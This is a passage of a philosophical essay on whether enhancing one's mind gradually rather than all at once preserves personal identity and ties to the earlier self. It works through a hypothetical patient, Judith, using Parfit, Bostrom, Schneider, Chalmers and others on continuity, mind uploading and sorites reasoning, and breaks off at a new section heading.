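# Gradual and rapid self-enhancement: whether growing slowly protects identity and meaning

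## What does it mean to enhance oneself gradually rather than all at once?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human capacities above what good health requires. This definition excludes ordinary medicine, which also improves people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* gives the example of steroids that return an allergy sufferer's breathing to normal, a therapeutic improvement that hardly anybody disputes. Self-enhancement means choosing to raise one's own mental or bodily capacities. The more ambitious kinds are not yet possible, but philosophers already argue about them. Some who think self-enhancement could be good advise that a mind should grow in small steps, and that the person who takes each step should choose it and approve of it.

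That advice bundles several recommendations together, and an example helps to separate them.

### One person, two routes

Judith is forty and healthy. A clinic can give her a better memory, sharper reasoning, a deeper understanding of music and a wider emotional range than any human has ever had. On the overnight route, the whole change happens while she sleeps. On the century route, she visits once a year for a hundred years, and each visit changes her so little that her friends might not notice. She ends up with the same capacities either way.

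The century route lasts until Judith is about 140, so to keep the comparison fair we can suppose that the clinic stops her ageing at forty on both routes. Having the same capacities also doesn't mean having the same mind. On Wednesday morning the overnight Judith remembers only forty years of ordinary life, whereas the other Judith finishes with another century of memories. It makes more sense to compare the two women at 140, when they have equal capacities and equally long pasts. By then the overnight Judith has been greatly enhanced for a century, while the other has spent that time changing gradually.

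If only the end result matters, Judith has no reason to prefer the century route and some reason to avoid it, since she waits a hundred years for what she could have had on Wednesday. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) argues that some ways of being far beyond the human would be very good, and that it could be good for people now alive to become such beings. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Because both routes lead to the same being, the advice to go slowly has to be about how Judith becomes that being.

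### Step size, pace, approval and end point

The word "gradual" covers four things that Judith could vary separately. Step size is how much changes at once, pace is how much changes per unit of time, and the end point is how far the process goes in total. The fourth is approval. Its demanding version, stepwise endorsement, requires the person at each stage to approve the move to the next.

Some arithmetic shows how loosely these hang together. Pretend that a single number measures Judith's capacities and that the clinic multiplies it by ten. If a hundred equal proportional steps of size s do the job, then

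(1 + s)^100 = 10, so s ≈ 0.023.

Each visit adds about 2.3 per cent. Ten visits would leave her at 1.26 times her starting level, and two hundred would take her to a hundred times that level. So a rule that every step must be small doesn't limit how far she goes. It doesn't limit how fast she goes either, because the clinic could perform a hundred steps in one day, one every fourteen minutes or so.

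Approval is independent of the other three. Growing up is slow and happens in tiny increments that add up to an enormous change, yet no infant approves any of it. If Judith takes the overnight route, she may deliberate for ten years, interview everyone who has gone before her and then consent with a clear head. She has approved the change as carefully as anyone could wish, but only once, and only before experiencing any of it.

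The table sets out six routes she might take.

| Route | Largest step | Time taken | Who approves | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight | Tenfold | One night | Judith at forty, once | 10 times |
| Century | 2.3% | 100 years | Judith, at every visit | 10 times |
| Hundred steps in a day | 2.3% | 24 hours | Judith, every 14 minutes | 10 times |
| Long wait, then a leap | Tenfold | 100 years, nearly all of it waiting | Judith at 140, once | 10 times |
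| Standing order | 2.3% | 100 years | Judith at forty, once | 10 times |
| Early stop | 2.3% | 10 years | Judith, at every visit | 1.26 times |

A Judith who waits a century and then leaps has the same average pace as a Judith who takes the century route, so a slow average doesn't guarantee gradual change. The standing order looks just like the century route from outside, but the clinic never asks for her approval again. Bostrom evidently treats pace and approval as separate too, since he lists gradual change and free choice at each step as two of the seven conditions that favour the survival of identity.

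Step size is harder to define than the arithmetic implies, because real capacities can't be reduced to one number. Bostrom ranks his examples by how easy it is to say what would count as an improvement. Extra years of health are straightforward. Cognition is harder, because it has many interacting parts, and it is not obvious how much a person should want to forget. Emotion is harder still, because people disagree about which kinds of character are excellent. Step size also depends on what one chooses to measure. Bostrom imagines a therapy that permanently disables ageing while the patient sleeps. This would be a huge step in years of healthy life, but perhaps almost no change in how the patient thinks and feels the next morning.

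### Moderate, radical, posthuman

The usual terms in this debate describe how far enhancement goes. Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who accepts some enhancement but opposes much of it, defines moderate enhancement as improvement to a level within or just beyond what is now possible for human beings, and radical enhancement as improvement to a level far beyond that. Running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years would be radical. Agar admits that the border is vague and bases his argument on the clear examples. He rejects radical enhancement partly because he expects enhanced people to lose interest in their earlier lives.

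Under Agar's definition, a person could become radically enhanced at any speed, although "radical" suggests suddenness in everyday English. Whether a change counts as moderate also depends on the baseline, the fixed earlier state with which we compare later ones. Judith's sixtieth visit changes her only modestly from how she was after her fifty-ninth, but it leaves her with nearly four times the capacity she had at forty. Agar's own baseline is what human beings can do now, and it stays fixed as Judith changes.

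Bostrom's term is "posthuman capacity". He means a general central capacity that greatly exceeds the most any current human being could attain without new technology, and he lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive;
- cognition, which takes in memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics;
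- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to events and other people.

A person needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. Judith therefore becomes posthuman as soon as the clinic stops her ageing, before it enhances her mind. Enhancing herself gradually over a century would require either a posthuman healthspan from the start or treatment that keeps renewing her health along the way. Since the term "posthuman" marks a threshold in a single capacity, it is a weak guide to how different the person has become.

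Bostrom describes how gradual enhancement might feel to the person undergoing it. In the early steps you feel stronger and more energetic, and a minor knee complaint clears up. You concentrate better, notice how many of your beliefs you had never examined, and hear structure in music that you used to miss. Gossip magazines still amuse you, though in a different way, and you get more out of Proust. Instead of watching four hours of television a day, you play in a jazz band and work on your first novel. You used to spend weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, but now you have new friends, and together you set up a local group that campaigns for political prisoners. Bostrom points out that all of these changes lie within the natural human range.

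Bostrom then jumps ahead to your 170th birthday. You have invented art forms that depend on senses and abilities you used to lack. You and your contemporaries speak a language that grew out of English over the past hundred years, and it lets you share thoughts that no unenhanced human could think. You play a game that is more fun than anything in your first century of life, and things are still getting better. In a footnote, he adds that mental growth would have to continue to keep an extremely long life from becoming static or repetitive.

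He offers the sketch to make an idea plausible, and he concedes that imagination fails at later stages. But he leaves open how gradual the change is. He says almost nothing about the many decades between the jazz band and the 170th birthday, so the reader doesn't know how many steps there were, how large the largest was, or whether anyone paused to approve them. A single enormous leap during those decades would be consistent with everything he writes. The old friends also drop out of the story early, while every change is still moderate by Agar's definition.

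### Four ways of asking whether she is still there

If Judith cares whether she enhances herself gradually or all at once, a likely reason is that she wants the resulting person to still be her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) observes that people seem justified in having a special concern for one future person above all others, and that identity seems to be the reason. However, "still her" can mean several things.

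Numerical identity is being one and the same individual at two times, as opposed to being merely similar. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011) asks what makes a woman of 50 and the girl she was at 15 one person, when they may resemble each other so little. This sense of identity is easy to confuse with the one people use when they say that prison or parenthood made a woman a different person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, that remark is about what sort of person she is, and it presupposes numerical identity, since she must have existed both before and after the change.

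Philosophers disagree about what numerical identity consists in. Some think a person lasts as long as a certain living body does. Many others think it depends on a person's psychology, and their accounts use two technical terms.

Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of the direct mental links between a person at two times. Judith remembers last summer, carries out an intention she formed in March, and still holds most of the beliefs she held yesterday. Each of these is a link, and connectedness comes in degrees because there can be more or fewer of them. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most of the later discussion, calls connectedness strong when there are at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly every actual life. Max More thinks Parfit's description of the links is too thin. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* (2014),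 part of More's dissertation, gives a longer list: memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects. He complains that most philosophers writing on identity have ignored abilities, an omission that matters especially here because abilities are what enhancement alters. On More's list, each of Judith's visits affects at least one kind of link, however small the change.

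Psychological continuity is an unbroken chain of strongly connected stages. The encyclopedia entry on personal identity shows that continuity can hold without connectedness, using a story descended from eighteenth-century objections to the idea that memory makes the person. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. Years later, as a lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age she remembers her legal career but has forgotten her youth entirely. An overlapping chain of memories still connects her to the student through the lawyer. Continuity is transitive, which means that it carries over from link to link, but connectedness is not. The University of Kentucky lecture handout *PHI 350 Parfit* reports that Parfit suspected connectedness may be the more important of the two in what people want from survival, which leaves open whether Judith should be satisfied with a chain.

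Narrative identity is the life story and self-conception by which a person understands herself, which is close to what people mean by identity when they speak of an "identity crisis". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the properties by which people define themselves may change over time, and that two people with the same properties can feel differently about which of them matter. Someone can also be wrong about these properties, like a man who believes he is Napoleon and defines himself by it. Judith might therefore remain numerically the same person but lose a coherent life story, or have a coherent life story that is false.

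### What slow growth is supposed to protect

People who recommend the century route over the overnight one have at least five different goods in mind, and they do not always say which:

- survival as the same person, so that the woman of 140 is Judith and not a successor who has taken her place;
- ties to the earlier self, so that the memories, affections and projects Judith has at forty still count for something at the end;
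- approval of the result, so that what she finally becomes is something she has endorsed;
- a supply of worthwhile experience, so that she does not run through the pleasures and challenges of each level too quickly, or miss them altogether;
- the ability to catch mistakes, so that if a change goes wrong she, or somebody else, can notice and stop.

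## Does a gradual route keep the same person in existence?

Survival comes first among the five goods, because the other four are worth little to Judith if somebody else ends up with them. Aristotle noticed that we wish our friends the greatest good, which might seem to be becoming a god, but a friend who became a god might no longer be the person for whose sake we wished it. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, applies this to enhancement and argues that consent is also at stake. A person's right to alter herself covers only changes she survives. If Judith doesn't survive the treatment, the clinic has destroyed her and used her body to make somebody new, who never consented. Morally, that looks more like engineering an embryo than treating a willing adult.

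Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, makes a similar argument from self-interest against transhumanism, the movement to transform human beings through technology. A sharper mind doesn't benefit the person who bought it if someone else ends up with it. Schneider calls a property essential if a person can't lose it and go on existing, and she thinks that knowingly trading such a property for superintelligence would amount to suicide. In her example, you link your retina to the internet in 2025 and add circuits to your working memory. Later you extend your life, and by 2060 a series of small alterations has made you posthuman. Even though the change is gradual, Schneider thinks you need to know what you essentially are before you begin.

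Walker suggests that our reaction to Aristotle's example may depend partly on speed, because we tend to picture the friend turning into a god in an instant. If she grew wiser over decades, with no noticeable change from one day to the next, we might be less inclined to say that she had ceased to exist. He uses the term "gradualism" for the view that identity might survive radical change so long as the change is gradual. On this view, Judith could claim a right to a hundred small treatments but not to the overnight one.

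Walker offers gradualism as a fallback, then questions whether anybody needs it. He imagines a species closely related to ours whose babies turn into adults overnight when they are two days old, with a language and knowledge of their culture encoded in their DNA. He asks whether these people would be wrong to say that the adult is the same individual as the baby. Caterpillars go through something similar. The example makes it hard to insist that no *organism* could survive so sudden a change. It is weaker evidence about minds, because a two-day-old has hardly any memories or plans to carry over, whereas Judith has forty years' worth.

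### Bostrom's seven conditions

Bostrom believes that a person could survive becoming posthuman, and he lists seven conditions under which the case for this is strongest. He has both numerical and narrative identity in mind. The last column applies his list to the overnight route.

| Condition | Concerns | Could the overnight route meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The change adds or improves capacities and sacrifices none | Content | Yes |
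| (b) The change happens gradually over an extended period | Speed | No |
| (c) The person freely and competently chooses each step | Consent | Yes, though there is only one step |
| (d) The new capacities still let her exercise the old ones periodically | Content | Yes |
| (e) She keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions | Content | Yes |
| (f) She keeps many of her relationships and social connections | Content | Yes, at least at first |
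| (g) The change fits her life story and her conception of herself | Content | It depends on the story |

Of the seven conditions, one is about speed, one is about consent, and five are about what changes and what stays, although (f) concerns Judith's surroundings and (g) concerns how she sees herself. The speed of a treatment therefore doesn't determine whether it meets most of the conditions.

In Bostrom's example of a doubtful case, Joe Bloggs gradually turns into the composer Joseph Haydn, in body and mind. Haydn's life may well be better, even by Bloggs's standards. But Bloggs would have to lose all his memories, goals and skills and his entire personality, and Bostrom thinks it far from clear that he would still exist at the end. Someone who becomes posthuman could keep all of these. Both changes can be as slow as we like, so they differ in what the person keeps.

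Bostrom doesn't treat the conditions as strictly necessary. He thinks enough of a person's identity could survive even if a transformation missed some of them, and he warns against judging technology by a stricter standard than we apply to migration, career change or religious conversion. A sudden change in someone's prospects doesn't end her existence either. A prisoner with one day to live who receives a pardon and can expect another forty years is still the same person, even though his expected remaining life is suddenly 14,610 times longer.

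Bostrom's main comparison is to growing up. An adult has vastly greater cognitive capacities than she had as an infant, though she has lost a few, such as the ability to pick up a new language without an accent. If a notion of identity is loose enough that she remained the same person through that change, she should also remain the same person through other changes that are no more profound, including some that would make her posthuman. On a stricter notion, growing up itself disrupts identity, yet nobody regards it as a misfortune. Either way, Bostrom sees no reason to fear the next stage of development.

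The second half of this argument establishes at most that losing identity, strictly understood, needn't be bad. It doesn't establish that anybody survives. Infants are also a special case because, like Walker's overnight adults, they have no settled projects or values to lose. And because human beings grow up slowly, an advocate of the century route can accept the whole comparison and say that it justifies only slow change. To find out whether condition (b) matters in its own right, we have to look at what numerical identity might consist in.

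### Where speed matters, theory by theory

On the biological approach, a human being continues to exist as long as her organism stays alive. DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, defends this approach and accepts that we could exist in a permanent coma, with no mental life. Judith's organism stays alive on both routes, so she survives both, and would also survive a hundred steps in a day.

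If we are essentially living organisms, going slowly doesn't obviously help when technology replaces the organism itself. Walker imagines a patient with a flesh-eating disease whose doctors replace his legs, then his stomach and heart, and eventually his neurons with devices that do the same jobs. The replacements take years, and everyone who knows him thinks he is the same person. Walker uses the case to question whether a person must remain a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Someone who thinks we are essentially organisms has to disagree with the patient's friends, however long the doctors take. Turner and Schneider (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Could You Merge With AI?* about the view that a person is essentially her brain. They invent a product called Merge, which augments a customer's mental functions and transfers them to the cloud over five years. If the brain theory is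 right, Merge is unsafe because it replaces parts of the brain with artificial components.

Other philosophers hold that a person is, or has, an indivisible soul. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, points out that this view places no limit in principle on the changes a person could survive, since her identity is a further fact beyond her bodily and psychological properties. It also leaves us unable to check whether she has survived. Judith's soul might remain through the overnight treatment, or it might depart at her thirty-eighth visit, and the woman who went home would behave the same either way. Weir thinks the only obvious precaution is to keep the enhancement as moderate as possible, which is advice about how far to go rather than how fast.

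Psychological theories are where people usually expect speed to matter. DeGrazia considers the bioethicist Walter Glannon's claim that gene therapy for cognitive or emotional disorders could alter a patient's identity, because it acts on the parts of the brain that support her mental life. DeGrazia calls this highly implausible as a claim about numerical identity, since the patient will remember her life before the therapy and will probably keep most of her intentions and attitudes. Psychological theories require that one mental life persist, and that life can acquire new abilities and traits. By this reasoning, Judith is still the same person after her overnight enhancement, provided the clinic only adds things.

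The result changes if the clinic also takes things away. Suppose the treatment wipes out 60 per cent of the memories, intentions and traits that link Judith to her earlier self. If this happens in one operation, fewer than half the links remain, and by Parfit's standard of strong connectedness the chain breaks. If the same loss is spread over a hundred visits, each visit removes only

1 − 0.4^(1/100) ≈ 0.009,

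or about 0.9 per cent of what is left. (This ignores ordinary forgetting and the new links that she forms.) Each stage is then strongly connected to the next, so the chain holds and Judith survives. It would hold just as well if the clinic crammed all hundred visits into a single day, as long as we compare each stage with the one right after it. What this theory rewards is small steps, and they needn't be slow.

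Some psychological theorists think a person need only keep a basic capacity, such as the capacity for conscious experience, to persist, so she could survive complete amnesia. On their view, neither the size of the steps nor their pace matters as long as that capacity remains. Glannon thinks a chain of psychological links isn't enough. He requires direct links of memory and intention, and he argues that these couldn't preserve a person's identity for 200 years or so, which would make a long route the dangerous one. Bostrom replies that plans can span centuries and that better memory would remove much of the problem. He adds that, by Glannon's reasoning, it would be undesirable for a small child to grow up.

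Schneider thinks most transhumanists hold a version of the psychological theory that she calls patternism, on which a person is essentially the pattern of computation in her brain. A patternist has to say how much the pattern can change before it becomes a different one. Schneider finds the extreme cases easy. Tiny robots that repair ageing cells would leave the person intact, but a procedure that erased her childhood memories would not. The harder cases include deleting a few bad chess habits or all memory of a failed relationship, and adding a memory chip for law school or a new sense such as echolocation. Schneider tentatively proposes that an enhancement might be safe if it altered the brain in a way that mimicked the brain's natural process of change. This is the best reason any of these theories gives for enhancing at something like a natural pace. But the standard is hard to meet for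 an enhancement like echolocation, which no natural process of change produces in a human brain.

### Replacing the brain one neuron at a time

The most discussed gradual route replaces the brain instead of improving it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), imagined a robot surgeon that swaps a conscious patient's brain for a computer simulation, layer by layer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes a similar process, which he calls gradual uploading. Tiny robots each attach to a neuron, learn to simulate it and then take its place, until no biological neurons remain. The alternative is to scan the whole brain, usually destroying it, and build a copy from the data.

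Chalmers first asks whether the patient would stay conscious. Her consciousness might vanish suddenly when one component is replaced, it might fade, or it might last throughout. If it vanished suddenly, we could divide that component into smaller parts and replace those in turn. Either the loss would then prove gradual, or replacing a single neuron would end her consciousness, which seems extremely unlikely. If her consciousness faded, she would at some point have lost her hearing, say, or her colour vision, while behaving normally and sincerely reporting that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so mistaken about her own experience, so he concludes that her consciousness would most plausibly last.

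That still leaves open whose consciousness it is. Chalmers grants that a molecule-for-molecule twin would have the same conscious states as he does, and that killing him and sparing the twin would still kill him. In Weir's account of Chalmers's argument about identity, you would surely survive if 1 per cent of your brain were replaced with a silicon circuit that does the same job, since otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing you without your knowledge. The same reasoning applies to the second 1 per cent, and so on up to the hundredth. Chalmers adds that friends and relatives would come to regard the process as survival, and that the stream of consciousness would be continuous throughout.

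Chalmers then speeds the process up, arguing that if you survive when it takes years, you should also survive when it takes minutes, seconds or no time at all. This ought to trouble anyone who favours the century route, because he uses the slow case to defend the instantaneous one. If he is right, slowness makes it easier to see that the person survives but does not help her survive.

Weir thinks the argument fails at an earlier step. He could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since otherwise fairly ordinary head injuries might be killing people without their knowledge. It doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego bricks, silicon circuits keep the brain working, but that matters only if continuity of function preserves identity, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir also reports two objections from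 Joseph Corabi and Schneider. Friends and relatives would accept any replica they couldn't tell apart from you, so their opinion proves little. There could also be consciousness at every moment of the process even if it belonged to you at the start and to someone else by the end.

Chalmers also gives an argument on the other side. Suppose that a scanner copies Dave onto a computer and leaves his brain unharmed. It seems natural to say that Dave is the man with the brain and the upload is somebody else, and it is hard to see why the upload would become Dave just because the original died. Chalmers leans towards optimism about uploading, but says he would hesitate to undergo a destructive version.

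In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), Wiley and Koene argue against the preference for slow replacement. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, reconstructs their case in two stages. The first compares scan-and-copy with replacing every neuron at once. Both can produce physically identical artificial brains, and the main difference is that the copy may be light years away while the replacement neurons are microns from the originals. It would be absurd for a person to survive a displacement of up to 93.264 centimetres and no further, so Wiley and Koene conclude that distance is irrelevant. The second stage applies the same reasoning to speed, comparing instant replacement with gradual replacement. At 1,000 neurons per second, replacing a brain takes about 1,000 days. If the process is sped up little by little until it is instant,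 there is no believable point at which the patient stops surviving.

Weber rejects the second stage. Nearly everybody accepts that a tree or a car can survive the gradual replacement of its parts. But if a mechanic throws out every part of your car and builds the same model from new ones overnight, you have a new car. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which the causes of an object's later states lie within the object itself. Your car exists and is red today largely because it existed and was red yesterday. Much of this causation continues through gradual replacement but little or none through sudden replacement, so speed matters only as a sign of how much of it continues.

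Weber's account gives the most promising reason so far for going slowly, because it connects slowness to something that could plausibly affect survival. But it applies to replacement, and Judith's clinic improves the brain she already has. If most of that brain is still there on Wednesday morning, most of the causes of her later states are still inside her, even on the overnight route. Weber's account would matter much more to a customer of Merge.

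### Small steps and the Combined Spectrum

Several of these arguments rely on the inference that because a tiny difference can't matter, many tiny differences can't matter either. The Combined Spectrum, a case Parfit constructed in *Reasons and Persons*, challenges this inference.

The combined spectrum is a long row of possible operations that scientists might perform on Parfit. In the first, they do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, so that he loses a memory or two, gains an apparent memory from the life of the film star Greta Garbo, and looks very slightly more like her. In each later operation, they replace a few more cells. In the last, they destroy his brain and body and build a perfect replica of Garbo at age thirty from new matter. The spectrum is "combined" because physical and psychological ties to Parfit weaken together.

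The person who wakes up after the second operation is surely Parfit, and the person who wakes up after the last is surely someone else. Yet neighbouring operations differ by at most a few cells and some trivial psychological detail, and it is hard to believe that such a small difference could decide whether somebody lives or dies. Parfit concluded that the question "Will that person be me?" has no definite answer in the middle of the range, and that once we know exactly how much physical and psychological continuity there will be, there is nothing more to know.

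This puzzle belongs to a very old family known as sorites paradoxes, from the Greek word for a heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand seems always to leave a heap, which implies that a single grain is a heap. The argument for the century route has the same shape:

1. Before the first visit, the woman is Judith.
2. If the woman is Judith before a visit, she is still Judith after it.
3. So after the hundredth visit, the woman is Judith.

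The argument is valid. If every visit preserves Judith, so does the series. The problem is the second line. We know only that each visit changes little, and the Combined Spectrum shows that small differences between neighbours are compatible with a total difference between the ends. Weber makes this point against Wiley and Koene when he notes that a chain of small, irrelevant differences may add up to a relevant one. Smaller steps make the second line more tempting without reducing the difference between the ends.

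Confidence can fall in much the same way. If Judith is 99 per cent sure that she will survive each visit given that she survived the last, her confidence that she will survive all hundred is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. She might reasonably be more than 99 per cent sure about each visit, but she would need a reason other than the size of the step.

Schneider uses a similar argument to reach a more drastic conclusion. She argues that a replica built elsewhere from a scan of your brain could not be you, since it plainly wouldn't be you if the scanner had left the original intact. She then imagines a doctor who replaces 1 per cent of your neurons with artificial ones at each appointment. You clearly still exist after the first appointment, but after the last you consist of entirely new matter, like the replica. Schneider thinks it absurd that one particular percentage should decide whether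 you survive, and concludes that something is deeply wrong with patternism.

Schneider's comparison with the replica is weaker than it looks, because new matter alone can't be fatal. She herself quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that our neurons exchange all their molecules within a month. A believer in souls can reply that a critical percentage exists but nobody can find it. Parfit would say that in a range of cases the question has no answer, just as there is no exact number of grains at which a heap stops being a heap. His reply makes the missing percentage much less of a problem for patternists, but it leaves Judith without the definite answer she was hoping for.

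A fourth reply is open only to those who think that a chain of links is enough. The operations in Parfit's spectrum are alternatives, each starting from Parfit as he is now, whereas each of Judith's visits begins where the last one ended. If survival requires only overlapping links, then a sufficiently gradual transformation into Garbo preserves Parfit, and Bloggs does survive as Haydn. Some philosophers may accept that. Anyone who finds it incredible, as Bostrom seems to, has to require that certain things last all the way through. Survival then depends on conditions (a) and (e), which Judith can meet at any speed.

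### Whether survival would still be worth wanting

Weir argues that the theories that make survival easiest also remove the reason for wanting it. On what he calls the intuitive view, survival is all or nothing and involves something beyond facts about bodies and minds. On the revisionary view, which Parfit held, survival is just physical or psychological continuity, which comes in degrees. Transhumanists use the revisionary view to explain how a person could survive having her nervous system replaced. But they also promise that *you* will escape death and enjoy the posthuman world, and Weir thinks this promise has its usual appeal only on the intuitive view.

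He takes two reasons for this from Parfit. First, suppose surgeons replace half your brain with silicon. If the revisionary view is right, whether the patient who wakes up is you depends on how much continuity we decide to demand. That decision is partly arbitrary, and nothing important could depend on it. Second, suppose technicians upload you to a computer. If they make one upload, it is you. If they make two, the uploads can't both be you, because they are not each other, and neither has the better claim. So you have ceased to exist, even though the procedure worked both times. It seems absurd to welcome one upload but dread two, and Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters.

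Ernest Sosa replies that somebody who loves cubes and then learns that they are simply six-sided solids with square faces should start valuing such solids rather than stop loving cubes. In the same way, he argues, if survival turns out to be psychological continuity without branching, we should value that. Weir answers with the example of a man who treasures amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. If he learns that it is just violet quartz, he may reasonably lose interest.

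Which comparison fits depends on why we valued survival to begin with. The amethyst collector cared about the magic. It is much less clear that people care about waking up tomorrow because they believe in an indivisible soul, since many people who have never believed in one are afraid to die.

Mark Johnston offers a compromise in which identity matters in ordinary life, but we may extend our self-concern to other people in bizarre cases such as double uploading. Weir objects that transhumanists are interested in exactly those bizarre cases. This objection is fair for uploading but weaker in Judith's case. She never divides and she keeps her body and memories, so Johnston could treat her as close to an ordinary case.

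David Lewis tried to avoid the problem by saying that when a person divides, two people were there all along, sharing a single past, and both survive. Parfit asked what happens if one of the computers is later destroyed. One of the two people then ceases to exist, although somebody psychologically continuous with him lives on. Lewis conceded that a person can then reasonably want only that someone continuous with him survives. Weir concludes that this approach doesn't rescue the ordinary desire for survival either.

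A transhumanist could also stop promising survival. Weir quotes Bostrom's remark that we can value things other than ourselves, and might be satisfied if some parts of us flourished even though we no longer counted as the same person. Weir expects few people to find this attractive. He adds that people who care about the continuities have reason to prefer enhancements that preserve as many of them as possible, which means changing human nature as little as possible.

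His dilemma is a weaker objection to enhancement in particular than it first appears. If the revisionary view weakens Judith's reason to care about the enhanced woman of 140, it also weakens her reason to care about the unenhanced woman of sixty she would otherwise become. She still has to compare the two futures, which she can do by asking how much of what she cares about continues in each. Weir also directs his argument at replacing the nervous system with artificial parts, and leaves open how far it extends to more moderate proposals.

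### Choosing without a settled theory

Turner and Schneider doubt that anyone will settle these disputes soon, and propose ways for people to protect themselves in the meantime. They recommend "metaphysical humility" about any procedure that moves a mind to new material or drastically alters the brain. They want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to disclose the controversy over personal identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. Buyers could also receive counselling, as patients considering genetic tests do at many American medical centres.

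They also separate survival from consciousness, because they think consciousness may be easier to test. Schneider's "chip test" would involve patients who receive artificial components in brain areas responsible for consciousness. If a patient reported losing part of her experience, this would be evidence that the chip was a poor substitute. The test can't detect the failure Chalmers discusses, in which a perfect functional duplicate would give the same reports whatever had happened to her experience. As Turner and Schneider acknowledge, no similar test could tell a person from her replica, since both would remember the same life and claim to be her.

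For now they advise people to avoid certain invasive enhancements that replace brain tissue with chips, and to choose biological ones instead. A customer who followed this advice would avoid Merge and choose something like Judith's clinic, if the clinic works by improving living tissue. The advice is about what goes into the brain, so it would be the same whether the treatment took a night or a century.

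## How much of the earlier self is left at the end?

Judith could survive the century and still have little in common with the woman who began it. If the chain holds from each visit to the next, then on most psychological theories the woman of 140 is Judith. But at forty, Judith may also want that woman to remember her sister, look after the garden she has just planned, and still laugh at the same things. An unbroken chain doesn't guarantee any of these direct links.

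In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) counts a person as strongly connected to an earlier self if they share at least half as many psychological links as usually hold over a day. He is strongly connected to the man he was yesterday, but ordinary life, without any enhancement, has ended his strong connection to the man he was twenty years ago, few of whose experiences he remembers.

### What compounding does

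The following figures are illustrative, since nobody can count the links in a mind. Suppose that each visit spares 99 per cent of Judith's memories, traits and plans, old and new alike. After n visits, the share of her original links that remains is

0.99^n, or about 0.37 for n = 100 and about 0.007 for n = 500.

Fewer than half the original links remain after the sixty-ninth visit, and under 1 per cent after the five-hundredth. Yet no single visit comes close to breaking the chain, because each keeps 99 per cent of the links and Parfit requires only half. His definition counts links over a day, however, so a hundred such visits within 24 hours would not meet it. Smaller steps alone don't preserve more of the original links. If the clinic halves each step and the loss halves with it, Judith needs two hundred visits instead of a hundred to get equally far, and she still keeps about 37 per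 cent of the links (0.995^200 ≈ 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

This calculation unrealistically treats all links as equally fragile; people seldom forget how to speak, for example. If a fifth of Judith's links were permanent and the rest faded as before, she would keep 49 per cent after a hundred visits and would never fall below 20 per cent. How much this should comfort her depends on what the permanent fifth contains. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing in two, like amoebae. The first is Eve, and the fiftieth person down the family tree is Quinquagesima. An unbroken chain joins them, and Quinquagesima has inherited Eve's knowledge of many facts and her ability to speak and swim, but nothing that set Eve apart from others. In an earlier paper, *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit compares such a distant descendant to his own great-great-grandson.

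Parfit's second example is closer to Judith's situation. He imagines people whose bodies last for ever and who change slowly, with direct links that span about five hundred years. When one of them says he once explored the Himalayas, listeners can't assume that he remembers it, that his character was similar then, or that he is still carrying out any plan he had at the time. Parfit suggests that these people should use "I" only for the parts of their lives to which they are most strongly linked, and should describe the rest as the doings of "an earlier self".

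Parfit rejects the view that only the chain matters, which would imply that Judith shouldn't mind what she loses along the way. Suppose he learns that in two days' time, the only experiences he will remember will be tomorrow's. The chain of memory will hold, since each day he will remember the day before, but most people would deeply regret such a loss. He could also stop loving everyone he now loves without any break in the chain. Parfit isn't consistent about whether connectedness matters more than the chain. When he defines the two relations, he calls connectedness the more important in theory and in practice, but a hundred pages later he says he knows of no argument that either matters more, and assumes that neither does. On either ranking, Judith has reason to want connectedness as well as the chain.

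### Where the losses might come from

So far we have assumed that she loses 1 per cent of her links at each visit, without asking why. There are at least three possible explanations, and they have opposite implications for how fast she should go.

The loss might depend on how much capacity she gains, so that becoming ten times as capable breaks the same share of her links to her earlier self at any speed. It might depend on speed, because a mind that changes fast has less chance to carry things over. Or it might depend on how much time passes, because people forget things and change their minds over the years even without enhancement.

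To compare the three assumptions, we set each so that 37 per cent of the links remain after the century route. For the second, we also suppose that doubling the pace quadruples the loss per year (with losses measured so that they add up over time). If Judith takes T years to reach ten times her starting capacity, the share of links left at that point is 0.37 on the first assumption, 0.37^(100/T) on the second and 0.37^(T/100) on the third.

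| Time taken | Loss depends on capacity gained | Loss depends on speed | Loss depends on time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One night | 37% | Practically none left | Practically all left |
| 50 years | 37% | 13% | 61% |
| 100 years | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 200 years | 37% | 61% | 13% |

On the first assumption, the two women have equally few of Judith's old memories and attachments, however slowly the change happened. The slow route does keep the chain of continuity unbroken, which an overnight loss of 63 per cent would not. That is an advantage if continuity matters in its own right, as Parfit thinks.

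Slowness helps a great deal under the second assumption but seems to hurt under the third, although much of that apparent harm comes from when we measure. The table compares the women at the moment each reaches ten times. If we compare them at age 140 instead, both have lived through the same hundred years and lost the same 63 per cent of their links. An unenhanced Judith would have lost those links too, if she had lived that long.

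### Whether adding capacities breaks links

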